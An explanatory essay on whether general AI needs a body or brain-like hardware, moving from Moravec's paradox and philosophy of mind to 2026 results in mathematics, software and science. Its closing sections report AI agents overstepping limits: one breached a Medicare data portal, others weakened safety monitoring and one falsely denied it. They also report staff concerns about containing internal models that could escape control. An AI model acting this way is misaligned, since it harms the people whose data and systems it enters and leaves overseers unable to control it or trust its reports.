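Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. A program could play good chess, but no robot could match a one-year-old at recognising objects and moving around. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to refine our ancestors' sight and movement, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. Walking feels easy because the brain does the difficult part without our noticing.

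Another explanation is the amount of data available. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trained its first general robot model in 2024 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, or less than 14 months. People have put a great deal of writing on the internet for their own reasons, but hardly anyone records physical data such as the forces in their fingers when they tie a shoelace.

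The paradox is a reason to expect physical work to be among the last things machines do well. It is also evidence against the idea that reasoning has to develop from physical skill, because machines learned to reason while they were still clumsy.

### Acting through software, instruments and people

An agent without a body can still affect the physical world. Ma and Narayanan imagine one that must earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It fixes code and sells small programs online, then does more of whatever pays best. When a website requires proof that a customer is human, or a bank requires a signature, the agent asks a cooperative person to help.

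A scientific agent could rely on automated laboratories and technicians in the same way. A person or machine would still have to carry out every physical step, but the agent wouldn't need a body of its own. Slow experiments would delay a robot scientist just as much.

Working through other people has limits. An agent can talk someone through replacing a tap washer, because the person can stop to ask questions, but not through catching a glass that falls from a table, which reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds. Some skills are also hard to put into words, even when there is plenty of time. A surgeon can describe how much resistance healthy tissue offers, but a beginner has to feel it. For such work, a system needs either a skilled person or a body it can control well.

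### Robots that combine vision, language and action

Engineers now extend models that handle text and images so that they can also control robots. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces commands for a robot's motors. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, wrote each movement as a short string of numbers for how far to move the arm, how to turn it and how far to close the gripper, so the model could learn movements the same way it had learned words.

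Because RT-2 had also learned from the web, it could follow some instructions that no robot had practised, such as picking up an object to use as a hammer. In situations absent from its robot training, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor, RT-1. The results of three tests, which differ too much for a direct comparison, show where robots have had difficulty:

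| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, 2022 | 101 instructions in a mock kitchen | Chose the right steps 84% of the time and carried them out 74% of the time |
| RT-2, 2023 | Objects and settings absent from its robot training | Succeeded 62% of the time |
| Winner of the BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2025 | 50 long household tasks in a simulator | Scored 26%, with credit for partly finished tasks |

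Long tasks are hard because errors build up. If a robot gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will finish a 20-step task only 36 per cent of the time. Raising its reliability to 99 per cent a step would bring that to 82 per cent. Robots therefore gain a great deal from learning to notice and correct their errors.

Physical practice seems to help with this. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported on a model that learned from its own attempts and people's corrections as well as from demonstrations. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The best robots at the end of 2026 are probably better still.

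In *Embodied Intelligence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider the supply of data the critical bottleneck for such models. Developers can record people operating robots, which is slow, or generate data in a simulator, which may not match the real world. Many do both. Jiang and colleagues regard bodies as a foundation for general intelligence, but RT-2 and SayCan suggest that the body can come later, because in both cases engineers connected a robot to a model that had already learned from text.

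A general agent could also use different bodies for different jobs. A laboratory might connect the same agent to a liquid-handling machine in the morning and a microscope in the afternoon, even though the agent had neither while learning chemistry.

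## Whether general intelligence needs brain-like hardware

General agents run on silicon chips, which are very unlike a brain. People who think this will hold them back may have different kinds of likeness in mind. A machine might need the same material, living cells that run on sugar and oxygen. It might need the same organisation, such as the brain's feedback loops and its way of storing memories, whatever it is made of. Or it might need similar efficiency, so that its work doesn't take too much energy.

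Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, separates intelligence, which concerns what a system can do, from consciousness, which a system has if it feels like something to be that system. An unconscious machine might still find a drug for Chagas disease. Several famous arguments about brains and computers concern only consciousness or understanding, so they could be correct without giving a reason to expect less useful machines.

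### Functionalism and multiple realisability

In the 1960s, some philosophers held that pain is a particular state of the brain. Hilary Putnam objected that an octopus can presumably feel pain although its brain is very different from ours. He proposed that a state is pain because of its causes and effects. Injury produces it, and it makes the animal pull away and avoid the same danger later. This view is called functionalism, and the idea that very different physical systems can share a mental state is called multiple realisability.

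Something can be multiply realisable, meaning that it can be made from different materials, and still not work in every material. *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (Chirimuuta, 2026) describes the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's distinction between mousetraps and computations. People can make a mousetrap from wood or steel, but it has to be rigid enough to hold a mouse. A computation only needs parts with enough distinguishable states. If thinking is computation, silicon will do, but if it depends on more specific physical properties, as a mousetrap does, somebody has to find out which materials work.

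Functionalists often support their view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person would behave as before, and it seems odd to suppose that their experience would fade unnoticed. The philosopher Ned Block replies that the argument assumes its conclusion, because experience would change if it depends on living cells.

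Other critics doubt that such parts are possible. Seth cites Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, a signalling chemical. It passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon cell would need to detect it in an impractical number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016) that a functionalist can still reject the usual claims about multiple realisability.

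Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, compares artificial neurons to artificial hearts. Surgeons first implanted a Jarvik mechanical heart in 1982, but decades later they still used artificial hearts only as temporary replacements, because of problems with rejection, durability and power. Artificial lenses work in people's eyes for decades because a lens only has to bend light. If the comparison holds, engineers may never build a perfect substitute for a neuron. But a machine that designs drugs doesn't have to fit inside a skull or exchange chemicals with neighboring cells.

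### Searle's Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rule book. People outside send in stories in Chinese and questions about them. Searle knows no Chinese, but he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. His replies look exactly like a native speaker's, yet he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

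Critics reply that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded by imagining that he memorised the rule book and did all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This isn't decisive, because his brain might carry out a process that understands Chinese without his having access to it. Searle finds that absurd, but many functionalists disagree.

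Another reply is that the program could simulate every neuron of a Chinese speaker. Searle then imagines a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse (the junction between two neurons). The system produces the right answers, but neither the man nor the plumbing seems to understand them. Searle argues that the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not its causal powers, meaning whatever in the brain's biology produces understanding. He allows that other materials might have these powers too, and compares the question to whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll.

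If Searle's Chinese room argument succeeds, it still shows nothing about how useful computers can be, because the room gives perfect answers by assumption. A person who needed a Chinese contract explained would get the same help from the room as from a native speaker. Searle himself had no objection to using computers as tools.

The room would instead be useless because it would be far too slow, even though it would run the same program as a computer. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each short piece of text does roughly 200 billion calculations to produce it. At one calculation a second, a person following the rules by hand would need more than 6,000 years to produce one piece.

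### Seth's biological naturalism

Seth argues for biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. Unlike a computer, a brain has no division between program and hardware. Each neuron is constantly keeping itself alive, which affects the signals it sends. If experience depends on that activity, running the right program on silicon won't produce experience. Simulating a process usually doesn't reproduce it, since "nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer".

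*Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the reply that a simulated calculator really does add. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition. They are closer on intelligence. Computers do play chess, and Seth accepts that an accurate enough simulation of intelligent behaviour may count as intelligence.

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner also objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If so, engineers might be able to build them into a machine that isn't alive.

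Biological naturalism could make useful machines easier to justify. If digital computers can't be conscious, researchers who confine, test and alter a capable AI system aren't making it suffer. Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things, so building them from living neurons could renew the concern that they might suffer.

Seth also mentions a more radical possibility, that some forms of intelligence depend so closely on living matter that no computer could reproduce them well enough. To support this, someone would have to identify a task that living things perform and computers keep failing at, however much developers improve them.

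### Energy as an argument against functionalism

Thagard's argument is about cost:

1. Processing information in the real world depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on the material that a system consists of.
3. Therefore processing information depends on the material, and substrate independence is false.

Thagard grants that this isn't a strict proof and doesn't make AI impossible. "Depends on" here means only that a change in one thing causes important changes in the other. In that sense, the cost of a car journey depends on the engine, but diesel and electric cars can both reach the same town. If the argument is right, some materials would make a thinking machine too slow or too expensive, and engineers have to find out which ones.

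Thagard cites a 2020 estimate that an artificial neural network as large as a human brain would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the time, about the output of a nuclear power plant. That is 25 million times the roughly 20 watts a brain uses. A single AI data centre now draws more than half a gigawatt, so the power requirement is not prohibitive.

Chirimuuta extends the argument with the example of a person who signals with one forearm. If the arm can only be up or down, each signal carries one bit of information. If an observer can tell eight angles apart, it carries three bits for much the same effort. The second code is more efficient because it exploits what forearms can do, but for the same reason it is hard to transfer to something else, such as a lamp with an on-off switch. Brains evolved under pressure to save energy, so they probably use every helpful property of living cells.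 A computer that had to simulate all that chemistry would need vastly more energy than a brain.

Chirimuuta concludes that human-like AGI, meaning a machine that works the way the brain does and has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness, isn't feasible on digital hardware. Chirimuuta doesn't rule out an "alien" kind of intelligence on ordinary chips, which may be all a laboratory needs. Language models already write programs without simulating brain chemicals such as nitric oxide.

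### Whether language models resemble brains

A machine could be organised like the brain but made of different material. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested this with 43 language models and recordings of people's brains as they read or listened. They fed the same sentences to each model, noted the numbers it computed internally, and fitted a formula to predict the recorded brain activity from those numbers. Then they tested the formula on sentences they hadn't used to fit it.

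Brain recordings are noisy, so the researchers scored each model against the best result the noise allowed. For example, if no method could predict more than 10 per cent of the variation, a model that predicted 9 per cent would score 90 per cent. The best models scored close to 100 per cent on two sets of recordings and did less well on a third. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better.

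Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the same recordings in 2024 and found a serious flaw in the original method, which had divided the data at random. Neighbouring moments from one passage could therefore end up in both the training and test data. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring moments are alike, and a trivial measure of closeness in time predicted the activity better than the language models did. When they kept neighbouring moments together, sentence length, sentence position and simple information about the words accounted for most of what a trained model could predict in the main set of recordings.

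Some evidence of a resemblance remains despite this criticism. Richard Antonello and colleagues (2023) tested their formulas on whole stories they had held back, and found that predictions of brain activity improved by about 15 per cent as the language models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. But Antonello and Alexander Huth had found that the internal numbers of a program trained to translate German into English also predicted brain activity well. The models may do well because they capture information useful for almost any language task, which the brain also needs.

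One system can perfectly predict another without working the same way. The reading on a digital thermometer predicts the height of the mercury in a glass one, although the two measure temperature differently. These studies are better evidence that brains and language models represent some of the same information than that they share a design.

Some AI systems resemble the brain in design. Fellous and colleagues point to reinforcement learning, which resembles how the brain processes reward, and to image-recognition networks, which borrow from the visual system. Developers took these ideas from the brain, or found them independently, and ran them on ordinary chips.

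### What brains do that current models don't

Fellous and colleagues describe living things as learning over many timescales at once, from seconds to a lifetime. A language model has only two, a long and expensive training in which it learns and a period of use in which its weights don't change. A chemist who discovers that a reaction fails in damp air will remember it next year. A model can use the same fact while it remains in the text it is working on, but won't learn it permanently unless developers train it again.

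Training on new material also tends to damage what a network has already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Human brains seem to avoid much of this by storing new memories quickly in one region, the hippocampus, and gradually integrating them into the rest of the brain, partly during sleep. Developers can address the problem more crudely by mixing old material in with the new, as the FrontierMat team did.

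Other differences that Fellous and colleagues list are:

- **Feedback.** Signals in the brain also run backwards, from areas that interpret a scene to areas that first receive it. In most artificial networks they run mainly forwards.
- **Lasting internal state.** A brain's activity carries over from one moment to the next, while most models compensate for the lack of this by stacking up more layers, which takes more memory.
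- **Sparse activity.** Only some neurons fire at any moment, whereas language models multiply large, dense tables of numbers.

The lack of continual learning matters most for usefulness. An agent that works in a laboratory for a year should get better at that laboratory's work. Developers can let it keep and search written notes, which is enough for facts but less good for skills that are hard to put into words. A better solution might borrow from the brain, but it would be a new way of learning, and nothing suggests that it would need living cells. Programs can also have feedback and lasting state.

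### Comparing a data centre with brains

In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre then operating, had 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. That is enough to run about 47 million human brains at 20 watts each.

The comparison covers power, the rate of energy use, but does not measure how much work gets done per joule. If Colossus 2 did the mental work of 100 million people, it would be about twice as efficient as their brains. If it did the work of 10 million, it would be about a fifth as efficient. Nobody has a good way to measure how many people's work it does, because machines and people do different things. The figures also leave out cooling for the data centre and a body for the brain. A resting adult uses roughly 100 watts, so the same power would sustain only about 9.5 million people.

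A machine can use less energy than a person's brain on a single small task. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, and many people would need longer to write the same answer. But an agent that works on a problem for hours uses far more energy than one short reply.

Training also takes a lot of energy before a model can be used. By one published estimate, training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 1,287 megawatt-hours. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, so training GPT-3 took about as much energy as 370 brains use in that time. Newer models have taken much more. However, a model can be copied without training it again, while each person has to be brought up separately.

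Energy is also a small part of the cost of human thinking. If a machine needed 1,000 times as much power as a brain to do one researcher's work, it would draw 20 kilowatts, and a year's electricity would cost about $10,500 at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is far less than a researcher's salary, though the chips would add a good deal to the cost. A machine can therefore be much less efficient than a brain and still be worth using. Efficiency matters more in a battery-powered robot, or when so many machines are running that the electricity supply becomes a limit.

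### Neuromorphic chips

Engineers have tried to close the gap with neuromorphic chips, which borrow features of the brain. Ordinary computers spend much of their energy moving data between memory and processor. Neuromorphic chips keep the two close together, and many also save energy because their artificial neurons send signals only when there is something to transmit.

Hala Point, the largest such system Intel had announced by 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, which are much simpler than real ones, and uses up to 2,600 watts. That is about 10,000 times as much power per neuron as a brain uses, although Intel says the artificial neurons can run 20 times as fast.

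Results on useful tasks are promising but small in scale. In 2025, researchers ran a 370-million-parameter language model on Intel's Loihi 2 chip. It was up to three times as fast as comparable models on a small graphics chip, the kind of processor that runs most AI, and used half the energy. IBM's NorthPole, which keeps all its memory on the chip but doesn't imitate the firing of neurons, ran a 3-billion-parameter model in 2024. It was about 73 times as energy-efficient as the graphics chip that came closest in speed.

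Fellous and colleagues explain that memory inside neuromorphic chips costs more than 20 times as much per bit as memory in ordinary computers, which has mostly limited the chips to small recognition tasks. Leading AI models are far larger than the models used for those tasks.

Seth describes Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "mortal computation", in which what a system has learned can't be separated from the particular hardware that learned it. Such a system could save energy because its chips wouldn't have to behave identically. But developers could no longer copy a trained model, and its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed.

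### Living neurons on chips

Some researchers use real neurons. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs described DishBrain, a layer of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes. Electrical pulses told the cells where the ball was in a simplified version of the video game Pong, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal after a hit and random noise after a miss. Rallies became longer within about five minutes of play, which didn't happen when the cells got no feedback.

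The improvement was modest, and the cells still missed often. Kagan and colleagues called the cells sentient, by which they meant responsive to their surroundings. Other scientists objected to the word because most readers take it to mean having feelings.

In 2023, a team at Indiana University used a small ball of human brain tissue to help recognise which of eight people was speaking. Accuracy rose from about 51 to 78 per cent with training, but an ordinary program had to interpret the tissue's activity. In 2025, Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, a successor to DishBrain that keeps neurons alive for up to six months.

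None of these systems performs nearly as well as a cheap computer on the same tasks. They show that living neurons outside a body can adapt to feedback, and they may be valuable for testing drugs that act on the brain. As a route to general intelligence, they have the drawback of mortal computation, because a trained dish of cells eventually dies and nobody can copy it.

### Brain emulation

Brain emulation would reproduce a brain's organisation in a different material. Researchers would map every neuron and connection, then run the network on a computer. In 1986, researchers published a nearly complete map of the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does. The map shows which cells are connected, but not how strongly each one affects the next or how chemicals in the surrounding fluid change the cells' behaviour.

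In 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple computer model from it. The model correctly predicted that activating sugar-sensing neurons would activate the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, and most of its other predictions about feeding and grooming matched experiments. Another team has since fitted the whole network onto 12 Loihi 2 chips. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's.

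A working emulation of a human brain would be strong evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on living cells. Searle would still deny that the emulation understood anything, for the same reason he gave about the water pipes, but it could answer questions and do a job. It would also start with a human's limits, such as a short working memory. Existing AI systems do skilled work without copying a brain, so engineers who want a useful machine have little reason to wait for an emulation.

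## What general AI systems have done in use

In 2026, general AI systems proved famous theorems and rewrote large programs. This record is good evidence of what they can do, but weaker evidence of how much they have added, because nobody can observe what people would have achieved that year without AI.

Companies also choose which results to announce. A system that solves half the problems its developers give it needs about 20 problems to produce ten solutions, while one that solves one in a hundred needs about 1,000, but the two announcements could look the same. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten old problems and put the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried without success.

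### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard formula overestimates that number by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error can't exceed about 1.1 million at a trillion, with a similar limit at every larger number.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's general AI model. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, without an ordinary paper. A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that these proofs have so many steps that a computer generally has to check them.

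The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. They had checked four things:

- **The statement.** The wording of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already examined it.
- **The code.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- **The match between them.** Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
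- **The reasoning.** Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. It passed the same kinds of checks.

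In the letter that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and guiding Claude to a similar situation in the full problem. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", for example by working out how many times to repeat a central construction. The timeline attached to the letter runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

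Nobody knows whether Claude could have found the proof without Alpöge. Anthropic reported in August that an earlier attempt by Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had produced a new result about the function behind it. According to the paper on that result, which lists Claude as its author, Jarred Sumner, a software engineer, posed the problem and guided the work. Comparing the two attempts doesn't show how much Alpöge's expert guidance added, because new mathematics had also appeared between them, including OpenAI's October result.

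It is also unclear how long people would have taken without AI. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft of a different proof without AI and shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. Mowshowitz adds that, by Masullo's own account, the draft is far from ready and has many problems. If Masullo or someone else can repair it, AI may have brought the answer forward by only a few years.

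Selective reporting is less of a worry here than with most AI results. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who points out that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so Anthropic couldn't have picked it after finding that it was easy for machines. A week before the announcement, forecasters still didn't expect a solution until around 2035.

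### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they covered 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. This time the company said how many problems the model had attempted. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the number as about 4,000, so the model made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them, a very high rate for research problems that mathematicians had left open.

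The results also took little computing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used about as much as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chat service. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had ruined an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on it. None of the three had Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, around 45 per cent of the manuscripts had such code. The post also warns that AI-written code needs testing before anyone can rely on it, and that in November nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's collection.

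One test is whether the code proves what the paper says. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes a passage from the post about 290 of OpenAI's theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. For example, one manuscript offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result from the paper.

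### What the mathematics shows

These results settle one part of the dispute about bodies and brains by showing that a system that runs on ordinary chips and has never handled an object can do original work at the highest level in at least one field. But mathematics is almost all thinking, which is where Benjamin Jones's model predicts the largest gains, and a computer can check the answers. Williams raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that a model could solve the hardest problems in number theory but struggle to plan a wedding.

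The results also support general systems over specialised ones, at least in mathematics. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of six. The problems and the computing power differed, so this isn't a fair test of the two approaches, but it does show that a narrow design wasn't necessary to do this well.

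These results lend less support to letting systems act on their own. An agent searching for a proof needs freedom to choose its approach, but it only has to produce a text, which people can then check. A laboratory could obtain all of these theorems without giving the system access to a bank account or a stranger's computer.

The value of the theorems is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls earlier results of this kind "an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions, but adds that mathematical results vary greatly in importance. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis and mainly hoped that a proof would contain new ideas.

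Understanding the proofs is now the slow part. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, but the version of 22 November relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't fully prove. In August, Alpöge announced another result, on whether a six-dimensional sphere has a certain geometric structure, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. In Quanta Magazine, the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid described that paper as very poorly written. If a mathematician needed a month to understand each of OpenAI's 372 sets of results, understanding them all would take 31 years of work. Mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

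AI can ease some of this. Until recently, translating a long proof into Lean took people years. Xena's *FLT* (2026) describes how an Anthropic model produced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, ahead of a human project its author had been running. The much shorter version of the Riemann proof should help too. But a shorter formal proof can still be unreadable, and mathematicians can't use a checker to find out which idea matters.

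### Software

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner reports that Claude rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and Claude did the work in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

Even without sleep, one person would have had less than two seconds for each line. The engineer must therefore have relied mostly on automatic tests, which is possible because a port has an unusually clear goal. The new program should do what the old one did, and tests can check this within minutes. This is the kind of work where an agent has the greatest advantage over a tool that waits for approval. Building a new product is harder because the company first has to decide what the product should do.

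Nobody did the same port by hand for comparison, so the time saved is a matter of judgement, and such judgements can be badly wrong. In 2025 the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about current systems, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to be careful with self-reports.

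### Laboratory science

Most evidence about AI in laboratories comes from scientists' own reports. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech (*AI in Science: Early Insights*, 2026). The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

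Bottleneck models predict that pattern. If AI speeds up reading, writing and thinking of ideas more than it speeds up experiments, untested ideas will accumulate. Codreanu and colleagues similarly conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

Research can speed up even as the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose a laboratory's scientists think of ten hypotheses a month and test nine. With AI, they think of fifteen and test eleven. They now learn more each month, although the backlog grows by four instead of one. They could also choose the best fifteen ideas from a longer list, which the survey's figures wouldn't show.

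Seven hours is a modest saving, about 16 per cent of a 45-hour week. In the earlier example of a 36-month project, cutting the researchers' 24 months by that much would make the project about 12 per cent faster. That is far below the tenfold gain that Jones calls transformative, but the scientists who saved this time mostly used AI as an assistant.

The survey can't measure how strong the bottlenecks are. A backlog might also grow because a laboratory lost funding or staff. Two of the three organisations behind the study belong to a company that sells AI to scientists.

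### Gains beyond time saved

Output is easier to count than time. Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed about 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, though this may partly be because ambitious scientists are quicker to adopt new tools. The range of topics under study also shrank by nearly 5 per cent. Many of the papers date from before general language models.

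Korom and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, in a collaboration between OpenAI and the clinics' owner, Penda Health. Some clinicians had a general OpenAI model that read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of visits and found that these clinicians made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than clinicians without the model. The study found no clear difference between the two groups in how many patients later felt better.

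The best evidence comes from a specialised system. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers without causing more false alarms, while two radiologists working without it caught 73.8 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

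In drug development, gains at one stage can shrink by the end. Using specialised AI systems, the company Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to choose a target for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis and design a drug against it. Safety studies and early trials then took more than three years. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose breathed slightly better after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo got slightly worse. Larger trials are needed to determine whether the benefit is real and lasts.

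So far, the clearest gains for patients have come from narrow systems and from general models that advise clinicians. None of these gains required a general agent that acts on its own. This may partly reflect the age of the evidence, since a trial with results published in 2026 had to start with systems from several years earlier.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

An agent with access to other people's computers can do harm immediately, whereas an error in a proof does no harm until someone relies on it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), nobody told the government until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

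*Fortune* reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. A few days later, ABC News described two more recent cases, in which OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence in finishing a task, but had no satisfying explanation.

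These cases support the warning from Mitchell and colleagues that more autonomous systems can get around the limits people set, but they don't show how often this happens. OpenAI could publish only the cases it had noticed, and a count of 19 means little without the number of tasks the agents carried out. If an agent oversteps once in 100,000 tasks, a company that runs ten million tasks a day will have a hundred cases a day, while a laboratory that runs ten tasks a day will probably never see one.

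Minor incidents also can't provide the estimate of catastrophic risk that Bostrom's model needs. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its task is very different from one that tries to take control. But both would exploit the same weakness, which is that people can't yet rely on an agent to stay within its limits.

Some harm could also come from agents that do exactly what their users ask. Willison mentions that, shortly before OpenAI's August release, Anthropic had spent $100,000 using Claude to find weaknesses in cryptography. A company that finds such a weakness can warn the people who depend on the system, but a criminal with an equally capable model would not.

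### Staff doubts about release

In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. It also reported that these models are far more powerful than the public ones, and that the companies have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the employees think researchers can fix the problem, while others want training to stop.

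The report doesn't give the share of staff who hold these views, and outsiders can't examine the tests. But the employees have a financial reason to favour release, which makes their doubts more credible. Their companies now have to choose how long to pause before a launch, which is the choice in Bostrom's timing model.

Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI's October release shows what the public could still get from such models. Mathematicians received hundreds of results from a model they couldn't use, though OpenAI, not the mathematicians, chose which problems it worked on. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Such a model may still write code, run experiments and help build its successor, and if it escaped control, it would already be inside the company's own computers.
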